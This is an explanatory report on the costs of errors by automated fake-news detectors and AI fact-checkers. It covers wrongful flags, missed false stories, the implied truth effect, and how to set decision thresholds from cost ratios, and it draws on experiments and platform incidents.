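In a Penn State-led experiment, participants trusted fact-checks attributed to AI about as much as those attributed to humans. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes how 291 Americans saw six headlines in simulated social media posts, some with a fact-check attributed to an AI system and others with one attributed to humans. Participants considered AI objective and accurate but lacking in human judgement, and these views cancelled out.

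Participants also saw different explanations for the verdict. Some saw contradicting evidence, some a note about suspicious wording, and some no reason at all, which they liked least. Mengqi Liao, the study's first author, argues that an explanation lets people judge how a system reached its decision instead of just relying on it. That is plausible, but the experiment measured trust in the checker, not belief in a true story that it had flagged. The chatbots that He, Horne and Nevo tested gave explanations and nearly always cited sources, and people still followed their mistakes.

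Horne (2025), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, found that warnings attributed to AI worked modestly better against false information than warnings from other sources. The difference was clearest among people with little trust in news organisations. If they respond the same way to mistaken warnings, an AI label on an accurate report would do the most damage among the readers who are already hardest for news outlets to convince.

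In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that people use on X, also shifted beliefs, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The two chatbots gave opposite verdicts, one "true" and the other "false", on 13.6% of the X posts that both had rated. Whether a true post is wrongly flagged can therefore depend on which chatbot a user asks.

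### Does the doubt spread to other true stories?

People already make more errors by doubting true news than by believing false news, a "skepticism bias" that Pfänder and Altay found in their meta-analysis, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*. The bias was stronger for headlines shown with a picture, as they usually are on social media. If each flag also made readers doubt the stories around it, the total harm could be much larger than the harm to wrongly flagged stories alone.

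Warnings about false news can also lower belief in true stories, depending on the kind of warning. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,994 people, most of whom saw nine headlines, six false and three true. Some first read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one that Facebook had used. Others saw "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags under false headlines. The general warning lowered belief in both true and false headlines, while the tags had no detectable effect on headlines without a tag. So one mistaken label probably harms little beyond the story it is attached to, although the experiment never put tags on true stories.

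*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of messages on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. On a mock Facebook page, participants saw two posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage about misinformation. They then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

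In the United States, four of the six kinds of message made people more sceptical of the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points, and four of the six also did so in Poland. The messages contained no wrong flags, so the added scepticism is a side effect of warning people about misinformation at all.

The American fact-checks that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and raised doubt about true ones by 0.11. The second effect is small, but it matters because most news is true. If losing a point of belief in a true statement is as bad as having a point of misplaced belief in a false one, these fact-checks do more harm than good whenever fewer than about 23% of the statements people meet are false.

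There are good reasons not to lean too hard on that figure. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant. Most of the messages did not change people's trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. Both kinds of fact-check improved Americans' ability to tell the true statements from the false ones. And when Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, the good ones included. (Meta, Facebook's owner, helped to fund the study, which the researchers added to their declared interests in *Author Correction* (2024).)

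Research on general warnings has produced mixed results. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023), an experiment with 1,305 people, argues that warnings about the threat of misinformation can lower the credibility of accurate news. Hameleers and van der Meer, in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, tested several such warnings on 1,105 Americans and found no direct overall effect on people's ability to tell true from false. A detector that labels individual stories is closer to Clayton's tags than to these warnings. But if it flags so many stories that readers see the labels every day, the labels might start to work like a general warning, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

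### Which publishers collect the flags

Verma's passive-aggressive classifier flagged 0.57% of the true stories in its main test. If errors were random, an outlet that published 1,000 true stories a year could expect about six wrong flags. But earlier tests suggest the errors may not be random, because detectors that use only the text learn how certain outlets write and often do worse on publishers that were rare in their training data.

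Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*. They tested Fakebox, a detector with a reported accuracy above 95%, on a benchmark of 6,335 articles. Of the 3,171 real articles, it passed 1,159, flagged 1,477 as "biased" (meaning not written like real news) and was unsure about 535. Many of the real articles it flagged were not in a journalistic style and seemed to come from ordinary people writing about social issues. Words that tended to count against an article included "prison", "terror" and "Trump", which are hard to avoid in true stories about those subjects.

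Here is what different false positive rates would mean for an outlet with 1,000 true stories a year:

| Source of the rate | True stories flagged | Wrong flags a year |
|---|---|---|
| Verma's classifier, familiar topics | 0.57% | 6 |
| Verma's classifier, new topics | 5.5% | 55 |
| Xiao and Mayer's test of an ISOT detector on recent news | about 30% | 300 |
| Fakebox, as tested by Zhou and colleagues | 47% | 466 |

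These rates come from different detectors and collections, so the table shows only how widely the burden could vary.

A low average can hide such an outlet. If 100 outlets each publish 1,000 true stories a year and a detector flags 570 of the 100,000, its false positive rate is 0.57%. Suppose one outlet writes in a style that the detector associates with fake news, and 30% of its stories are flagged. That outlet gets 300 of the flags, and the other 99 share the remaining 270, fewer than three each on average. Nearly everyone would still say that the detector works well.

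Even random errors can hurt an honest publisher if the platform counts them toward a penalty. Suppose a platform restricts any outlet that collects three flags in a quarter. An outlet with six random wrong flags a year has about a 17% chance of reaching three in any quarter, and a little over a 50% chance of doing so at least once in a year. An outlet with 55 wrong flags a year would almost certainly be restricted all the time. Any penalty for repeated flags has this problem unless someone checks the flags before counting them.

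Aïmeur and colleagues argue that calling legitimate news fake can suppress minority or dissenting views. A program that associates a writing style with past falsehoods may keep penalising people who write that way, even after they change their behaviour. Aïmeur and colleagues did not measure this, but their argument is consistent with the signs of bias that Bozarth and Budak saw in 2020 against small and conservative-leaning credible sites.

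Unequal flagging alone doesn't prove bias. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, but so did professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters in earlier research. To separate bias from a real difference in accuracy, an operator has to compare how often the detector flags *true* stories from each group. This is hardest for the outlets most at risk. If an operator checks 50 true stories from a small site and finds that none were flagged, the detector's real false positive rate for that site could still be as high as 6%, ten times the average.

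Readers of small outlets also have fewer other sources for the same news. If a detector wrongly flags a Reuters report on an election, readers can find the same facts in dozens of other places. A village newspaper may be the only source for a story about contaminated well water, and an exile news site may be one of very few to report on a protest in its home country. Wrongly flagging such a story can keep the information from the people who need it, and they are unlikely to know that anything is missing.

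### Three wrongful interventions

Automated systems have mislabelled or blocked legitimate news several times, though the best-known cases did not involve detectors that judged whether a story was true.

In April 2019, while Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris was burning, YouTube displayed a panel about the September 11 attacks under news organisations' live streams of the fire. It had introduced these panels to give viewers reliable background on subjects that attract conspiracy theories. YouTube said that an algorithm triggers the panels and sometimes makes mistakes, and it turned them off for streams of the fire. The algorithm had misidentified the subject of the video rather than misjudged its accuracy, but a viewer could easily have taken the panel as a hint that the fire was an attack or a hoax.

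In March 2020, Facebook removed many posts that linked to legitimate reporting on the coronavirus. Guy Rosen, then its vice-president of integrity, blamed a fault in an automated system that removes links to abusive websites, and said the company had restored the posts. The system was a spam filter and also removed posts on other subjects, but the error came in the first weeks of the pandemic, when people badly needed health news.

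In the third case, in April 2024, Facebook blocked links to the Kansas Reflector, a small nonprofit news site, after it published a column critical of Facebook. When the independent journalist Marisa Kabas republished the column, Facebook blocked links to her site too. Meta apologised, called the block a security error and denied any connection with the criticism. The system had treated both websites as dangerous, so it blocked every story on them, not just the column.

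These three cases show how a platform's response can multiply the effects of one mistake, especially when it applies to a whole domain. They can't be used to estimate the false positive rate of fake-news detectors. Platforms may also usually correct mistakes more slowly than they did here, because all three cases drew wide press coverage, which most small publishers with a blocked link can't count on.

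### Labels, demotion, removal and time

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the platform does with the flagged story and how soon someone reverses the flag. News loses its audience quickly, so even a full reversal may come too late.

Suppose that a detector flags a true story as soon as it appears, that the story's hourly audience would normally halve every six hours, and that people who miss it don't come back later. If someone corrects the mistake after $t$ hours, the share of the audience that has already passed is

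$$1 - 2^{-t/6}.$$

| Mistake corrected after | Removal: audience lost | Demotion that halves reach: audience lost | Label: audience that saw the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 94% | 47% | 94% |

The six-hour figure is only an assumption. People may read a long investigation for weeks, while a tornado warning is useless within the hour. But for ordinary news, most of the damage is done before a day-long review ends.

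Adding Tafur and Sarkar's results allows a rough comparison of labelling, demotion and removal. Their participants recognised 58% of real articles as real when shown no verdict, and 34% when the articles were wrongly flagged as fake. If the correction takes 24 hours, a label would stop about 22 of every 100 potential readers from accepting the story as true, compared with about 27 for demotion and 54 for removal. Labelling therefore does the least harm on this measure, and it would still do less than removal if the assumptions were off by a fair amount. The difference between labelling and this particular demotion is too small to mean much.

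Labels do have a disadvantage that these numbers don't measure. A reader who sees a true story labelled false may end up believing the opposite of what happened and thinking less of the publisher, whereas removing the story leaves readers uninformed. Removal is also less public, which spares the publisher some embarrassment but makes the mistake harder for others to notice.

A publisher that loses reach usually loses advertising income too, since fewer people see the page. A platform can also cut off a story's advertising while leaving the story up, in which case only the publisher loses anything at first. That mistake is the easiest to undo, because the platform can repay lost income but can't restore lost readers. A small newsroom may still run into trouble if the payment takes months.

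Withdrawing a label stops new readers from seeing it, but does nothing for those who already have. Aïmeur and colleagues argue that if a system first treats a story as true and later finds it to be fake, the operator should tell the people who saw the original error. The same reasoning applies when a true story is wrongly flagged as fake. In experiments by He, Horne and Nevo, a chatbot's correct "true" verdict raised trust in a true headline by about a point, so a correction might well work. The verdict had less effect when readers saw both the chatbot and the headline as politically distant from their own views, so a correction may work least well on the readers who most need convincing.

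The effect of a wrong label may also fade on its own. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a two-wave study of 541 people by Grady, Ditto and Loftus, found that warnings on false political headlines worked well at first but became less effective over time. None of the experiments with wrong flags followed readers for long enough to check whether the same happens with true headlines, and none showed readers a flag and then withdrew it, so it isn't known how much of the lost belief comes back.

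## What happens when a false story is missed

When a detector misses a false story, people read it, and some believe it or pass it on. Many of them would have done so even with a warning. The harm from a miss is therefore only what a warning would have prevented, plus any harm the detector adds by making readers think someone has checked the story.

### How much a flag would have prevented

Flagging a false story prevents every later view if the platform removes flagged stories, but much less if it only labels them. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false posts, with some people shown warnings on a high proportion of the false ones. On average, the warnings cut belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, according to *Fact-checking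 works* (2024), a summary of the evidence by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

If 20 in 100 readers would believe a false story without a label, 14 or 15 would still believe it with one, so a detector that misses the story adds five or six believers per 100 readers.

Labels on real platforms may have less effect, because people have to notice them. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (2025) reports that Twitter-style tags had no effect on belief in false claims from state media, apparently because few participants saw the tags. Clayton and colleagues found that neither "Disputed" nor "Rated false" tags measurably reduced people's stated likelihood of sharing a headline. By contrast, Maldita.es quotes Meta as reporting that at least 53% of European Facebook and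 Instagram users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see a fact-checker's warning. Some of those people might have given up at any extra screen, so the effect of the warning itself is probably smaller.

A warning from a detector should work about as well as one from a person. In Horne's experiment, warnings attributed to AI also made people less willing to share false posts.

### The implied truth effect

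Once some stories carry warnings, readers may assume that a story without one has passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two experiments on American online workers.

In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half saw no warnings. The others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. In the group that saw warnings, the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without one, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. The effects were small, perhaps because the tag was easy to overlook.

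In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. Half the headlines were false. One group saw no stamps, another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Share who would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
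| False headline, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headline, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When a detector misses a false headline, more people would share it, for two reasons. In a feed with "FALSE" stamps, 36.2% of people would share a false headline that had no stamp, compared with 16.1% if it had one. Of that 20.1-point gap, 13.7 points are sharing that a stamp on the headline would have prevented, and 6.4 points are sharing that the stamps on other headlines caused.

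These numbers also give a minimum recall for a system that only labels. If it labels a share $R$ of false stories, the average change in sharing of false stories, in percentage points, is

$$-13.7R + 6.4(1-R),$$

which is negative only when $R$ is above about 32%. Below that, the labels increase the spread of false stories overall. The weaker tags in the first experiment give a break-even point of about 21%. In the earlier example where a platform scored only the posts that users had reported, recall over the whole stream was 39%. At that level, labelling would cut sharing of false stories by just 1.4 points, from 29.8% to 28.4%. Pennycook and colleagues note that the effect may shrink if people believe that most headlines go unchecked, so the break-even point for a real platform could be lower.

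The effect has a good side too, because it also raised sharing of unstamped true headlines by 3.6 points. And the participants' reasoning was sound. With 12 false headlines stamped, 16 of the 20 unstamped ones were true, compared with 16 of 32 in the whole set. For a detector with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, at prevalence $\pi$,

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{not flagged}) = \frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R) + (1-\pi)(1-F)}.$$

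An inflated benchmark score can do harm by leading readers to overestimate $R$ and trust unflagged stories too much. Suppose 10% of stories are false and a platform advertises a detector with 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate. A reader who believes these figures should put the chance that an unflagged story is false at about 1 in 440. If recall on current news is really 60%, the chance is 1 in 23.

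Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect. When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3% of participants thought the unstamped ones had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0% when both kinds of stamp were used. But a detector can't use this remedy by stamping "TRUE" on everything it passes, because it would also stamp the false stories it missed. Tafur and Sarkar's participants recognised fewer fake articles when the simulated detector called them real than when the articles came with no verdict.

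### Has anyone replicated it?

Clayton and colleagues found that the tags they tested had no detectable effect on untagged headlines. But an effect as small as the one in Pennycook's first experiment would be easy to miss with their sample of about 3,000 people, so the two results don't clearly conflict.

Most of the later support comes from studies of labels on AI-generated images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or altered images. In two of the three groups, three of those six had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels made the images they were on seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants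 in two experiments, also found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which combined focus groups with a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, is consistent with this. In a summary of the study, the German research centre CISPA warns that users are more likely to trust false content when it has no label.

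The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Whether an event happened or an image is authentic is also a different question from whether a story is true, since a genuine photograph can illustrate a false claim. The conditions for the effect do exist. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content and found the labelling inconsistent.

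### Some misses are much worse than others

Recall counts every missed story equally, even though some are more misleading than others. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by the British fact-checking charity and the University of Westminster, assessed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation. They circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and had tens of millions of views in total. Of these, 94 gave a substantively false or misleading picture, and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

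The researchers then asked what each item might lead to. They judged that 46 of the 112 (41%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harm, or had already done so, and that 66 (59%) had little or none. The potential harms fell into eight fields:

- serious social unrest or vigilante violence
- abuse severe enough to affect people's health or behaviour
- financial loss through scams and hoaxes
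- damage to individual or public health
- public engagement with the police and the justice system
- attitudes to climate issues that affect policy
- susceptibility to conspiracy theories that could lead to harm
- social and political attitudes that influence events

They also considered who might suffer. In 39 of the outcomes it was a large part of society or all of it, in 10 a particular group such as Jews, Muslims or trans people, in 8 individuals from no particular group, and in one a specific person. (These add up to more than 46, presumably because some items could have more than one outcome.)

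The sample isn't random, and the study rates potential harm rather than measured damage, but its counts still show how recall can mislead. A detector that caught the 66 low-risk items and missed the other 46 would have a recall of 59%, while one that caught only those 46 would have a recall of 41% but be far more useful. The issue is also growing for fact-checkers. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks.

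Some false stories do little harm when a detector misses them. Full Fact's *AI-generated video of England flag hung on building works shared online* (2026), for example, identified as fake a Facebook video that appeared to show a huge St George's flag hanging from scaffolding. Someone who believed the video would be wrong only about whether the flag was there.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a rumour spread in Iran that drinking alcohol protected against the virus. Alcohol is illegal there, and bootleg supplies often contained methanol, which is poisonous. The national coroner's authority counted more than 700 deaths from alcohol poisoning between late February and early April 2020, compared with 66 in the whole of the previous year. Not everyone who died was acting on the rumour, but even a small fraction of those deaths would be a greater harm than a large number of true stories wrongly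 flagged.

The third case is from Southport, in north-west England, where a teenager killed three girls at a dance class on 29 July 2024. Within hours, posts on social media gave a made-up name for the attacker and described him as a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The attacker was born in Cardiff. Police said the next day that the name was wrong, but that evening a crowd attacked a mosque in the town, and riots broke out elsewhere over the following week. The rumour was not the only cause. The case suggests that a warning label might have done little, since an official denial didn't stop the violence.

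How much harm a false story does isn't always obvious from its content. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) describes a clip in which a woman appears to argue that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because they disturb Muslims. One such video may have no effect, but dozens could plausibly feed hostility towards Muslims. The Full Fact and Westminster model includes cumulative effects of this kind.

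A detector can score well overall and still miss most of the dangerous stories. Suppose a test set has 1,000 false stories, of which 30 could get someone hurt. A detector that catches 960 of the 970 ordinary stories and 9 of the 30 dangerous ones has a recall of 96.9%, but it misses 70% of the dangerous ones. Aïmeur and colleagues describe this pattern as a fairness problem. A model may detect political fake news well while consistently missing rare but critical medical stories, and these failures most harm the vulnerable people who most need accurate information.

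This pattern is plausible because training collections contain few examples of rare kinds of story, and a dangerous rumour about an attack or a new disease often appears before anyone has published evidence against it. Even a separate recall figure for dangerous stories would be imprecise. A detector that caught 27 of 30 would have a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could be from about 73% to 98%.

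### A correct flag can come too late

Recall also doesn't measure how quickly a false story is flagged. A flag on the third day counts the same as one in the first minute, though by the third day most people who will ever see the story may have seen it.

In the best-known study of how fast false stories travel, published in 2018, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral analysed about 126,000 stories that circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The data are old and cover only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, which may have spread unusually widely.

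Checks have been much slower than that. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to apply its "Disputed" tag after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Facebook replaced that tag after about a year, so the delay is weak evidence about any current system, but it shows how long a process with several human steps can take.

The table shows the share of a false story's audience that a flag could still reach. The six-hour column is based on the same assumption as the earlier example of wrongly flagged news, and the other column is for a story that fades more slowly.

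| Flag arrives after | Audience still to come, halving every 6 hours | Audience still to come, halving every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 97% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 84% |
| 24 hours | 6% | 50% |
| 72 hours | 0.02% | 12.5% |

These figures are upper limits, which only removing the story would reach. If a label cuts belief by 27.6%, as in Martel and Rand's pooled experiments, labelling the faster-fading story after 24 hours would prevent less than 2% of the belief that the story would otherwise create. Readers who saw the story before it was labelled may also keep believing it, since Aïmeur and colleagues cite research showing that fake news can have lasting effects even after a retraction. Until the story is labelled, readers may also find it more believable if other stories already have labels, which is known as the implied truth effect.

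The best argument for using a detector is that it is much faster than human checkers. But a platform loses most of that advantage if it holds every flag for review before acting. A detector that searches for evidence may also find none in the first hours after a story appears, so its recall on a test set of old claims can greatly overstate what it prevents.

### How much does false news change what people think and do?

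All of this assumes that false stories do harm when people see them. Researchers disagree about how much.

The sceptics can point out that most people are fairly good at spotting false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen true item would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) reports on four large experiments in which truthful messages were more persuasive and more likely to be shared than false ones. This doesn't contradict the Twitter data, because rumours that attract fact-checkers have usually already spread. Sceptics can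 also cite the low estimates of how much fake news people see.

There is good evidence that merely seeing a claim makes it more believable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) describes how people judge statements they have seen before as truer than new ones. Earlier studies found this in people from 5 to 80 years old, and for fake headlines and rumours as well as trivia. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for truth. *Illusory implications* (2025) presents experiments that test whether casual exposure to a statement also changes belief in other statements that follow from it. It concludes that such exposure can create beliefs, not just a feeling of familiarity.

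Both sets of findings can be right, because people can tell most true headlines from most false ones and still become somewhat less sceptical of a falsehood each time they see it. Neither line of research measures behaviour. The best evidence I know of on that is about vaccines. In 2024, Allen, Watts and Rand combined experiments on persuasion with data on what Americans saw on Facebook. They estimated that links flagged as false by fact-checkers did little to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, mainly because few people saw them. Unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines had about 46 times the effect. Many of those were factually accurate but misleading stories, including some from mainstream newspapers. A detector that identified false claims perfectly would have had 100% recall and still let these stories through.

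If the sceptics are right, a typical missed story does little harm, and a platform should worry less about overall recall and more about side effects on true news, which makes up most of what people read. If repeated exposure is the main danger, misses do more harm than single-headline experiments suggest, and labels help less than they appear to, because people who see a labelled story are still exposed to its claim. Demoting or removing the story would prevent some of that exposure.

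The sceptics' case is weakest for dangerous stories. If a million people see a false cure and one in 10,000 tries it, that is 100 people, but a survey experiment with a few thousand participants would probably not detect any effect.

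## How to weigh the two errors against each other

A lower threshold catches more false stories but also flags more true ones, so whoever sets it has to decide how many wrong flags one extra catch is worth. Decision theory can turn that judgement into a number, but people have to make the judgement themselves, and they disagree about it for reasons that have little to do with detectors.

### From costs to a threshold

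Suppose a calibrated detector gives a story a probability $p$ of being false. Write $C_{FP}$ for the harm of flagging a true story and $C_{FN}$ for the harm of missing a false one. Flagging the story has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, because it is a mistake only if the story is true. Passing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

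*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the classic statement of this rule, for classifiers of any kind. The rule depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to measure either harm in money or lives.

The table gives the threshold for three cost ratios. The last three columns use the earlier invented example of eight stories, where accuracy was 75% at every threshold. They show the total cost of the mistakes, counting each mistake of the less costly kind as 1.

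| Wrong flag : miss | Flag when $p$ exceeds | Cost at threshold 0.85 | Cost at 0.60 | Cost at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10:1 | 0.91 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| 1:10 | 0.09 | 20 | 11 | 2 |

If wrongly flagging a true story is 10 times as bad as passing a false one, the operator should pass a story that is 70% likely to be false. Flagging it has an expected loss of 3 (0.3 × 10), while passing it has an expected loss of 0.7 (0.7 × 1). Similarly, Elkan points out that a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

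Picking a detector by its accuracy means choosing the 1:1 row. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected cost when both errors are given equal weight. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that more than half the papers at two of the conferences reported accuracy.

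Elkan warns against measuring the two costs from different baselines, so $C_{FN}$ should include only the harm that a flag would have prevented. On the earlier rough figures for labels, a wrong label stops about 22 in every 100 readers from believing a true story if the correction takes a day, and a right one stops five or six in 100 from believing a false story. If one lost true belief is as bad as one false belief, the cost ratio of false positives to false negatives is about 4:1 and the threshold is 0.8. If the story is a fake cure, and believing it is 20 times as bad as losing a true belief, the ratio becomes 1:5 and the threshold falls to 0.17. So a platform has good reason to use different thresholds for different subjects, provided it can tell which stories are dangerous.

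When people can't agree on one ratio, they can still compare detectors over a range of ratios. Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for false, 0 for true). It equals the expected cost averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, assuming that each operator uses the right threshold for their own costs. Their new version averages only over a chosen range. An operator who considers anything between 1:1 and 10:1 defensible would average over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.91.

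### Is the detector better than nothing?

A platform can always flag nothing. To see whether a detector improves on that, Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, recommend a measure called net benefit, which medical researchers use to evaluate diagnostic tests. In this report's terms it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}.$$

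Flagging nothing scores zero, so a detector beats it only if its own score is positive. In the earlier stream of a million items, 1% of them false, the 98%-accurate detector flagged 9,800 items correctly and 19,800 wrongly. Its score is positive only if $19{,}800\,C_{FP} < 9{,}800\,C_{FN}$, so a wrong flag must do less than about half the harm that a correct flag prevents.

The table below shows the same test for three of the earlier examples. Its last three columns give the net benefit per million items, where one unit is the benefit of catching one false story without any wrong flags.

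| | Helps if a wrong flag costs less than | Net benefit at 1:10 | At 1:1 | At 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% detector, every item | 0.49 misses | 7,820 | −10,000 | −188,200 |
| Verma's classifier, every item | 1.74 misses | 9,309 | 4,201 | −46,883 |
| 98% detector, reported items only | 12.25 misses | 3,888 | 3,600 | 720 |

The best option depends on the cost ratio. Scoring only reported items missed six in ten false stories, yet at a ratio of 10:1 it is the only one of the three options with a net benefit.

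A detector's scores can still be useful when its net benefit is negative. A calibrated detector that uses the right threshold for its cost ratio can't do worse on average than flagging nothing, because it flags a story only when flagging has the lower expected cost. The −10,000 means the threshold is too low for an operator who considers the two errors equally bad. Net benefit leaves out the effects of flags on surrounding stories, such as the implied truth effect, so a small positive figure is weak grounds for using a detector.

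Assel and Vickers get the cost ratio by asking doctors how likely cancer would have to be before they did a biopsy. A doctor who answers 10% will do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer, and so treats a delayed diagnosis as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An editor could answer the equivalent question about holding back a story, but it is harder than the doctor's because a wrong flag and a miss usually harm different people.

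### The cost ratio inside an F-score

Researchers who report F1 usually give no cost ratio, but the score implies one. The denominator of F1 is the number of false stories plus the number of flagged stories. Flagging one more story that has probability $p$ of being false adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, $2p$ to the numerator. This raises the score only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1. The threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half the best F1 the detector can reach, so it is never above 0.5. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this result.

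F-beta is a version of the score in which a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, extended the result to every $\beta$. On the usual scale, where $F$ is the best attainable score,

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{F}{1+\beta^2}, \qquad \frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1+\beta^2-F}{F}.$$

The second formula comes from setting this threshold equal to the expected-cost one. It gives these values:

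| Score maximised | Best attainable value | Threshold | A miss counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 1.02 wrong flags |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.5 wrong flags |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 wrong flags |
| F2 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 4.5 wrong flags |
| F2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 9 wrong flags |

Nobody chose these ratios, and they change in an awkward direction, because a worse detector has to flag stories on weaker evidence to maximise its F1. Lipton and colleagues show that if a detector can't tell true from false at all, it maximises its F1 by flagging everything. In a stream where 1% of stories are false, flagging everything treats a miss as about 100 times as bad as a wrong flag.

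The threshold also depends on what else is in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if it is the most suspicious one in its batch but passed if the others all score 0.5. A publisher could reasonably object if a true story were flagged because of the other items in its batch.

Some researchers do choose the direction of the trade deliberately. Lawal, Lawal and colleagues (2026), in *An Ensemble-Based Framework for Detecting Fake News and Mitigating Digital Misinformation*, combined three classifiers and picked the weight of each by searching for the highest F2. Their reason was that missing a fake story "can have great social consequences". They report 89% precision, 91% recall and an F2 of 91% on LIAR. A threshold that maximised that F2 would treat a miss as 4.5 times as bad as a wrong flag, although people often take $\beta=2$ to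 mean that recall matters twice as much. The paper argues for the direction but not for the amount, and says nothing about what wrong flags would do. (Its 90% accuracy also needs an explanation, given the 62% that BERT, one of the three classifiers, managed on LIAR in earlier work.)

Choosing a better $\beta$ isn't a reliable fix. Assel and Vickers compared four hypothetical cancer tests for a disease that 20% of patients had. Doctors who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk should prefer the test with 99% recall, even though it wrongly flagged 53% of healthy patients. F1 ranked that test last and gave the highest score to one that missed 40% of cancers. F3 ranked the tests correctly at 20% prevalence but not at 12.5%, so a $\beta$ that suits one stream may not suit the next. Vickers helped develop net benefit, so he isn't neutral, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

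### Is setting a threshold a value judgement?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug is free of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk. If Rudner is right, a detector that outputs "false" instead of a probability has a moral judgement built into it, even if its developer was unaware of making one.

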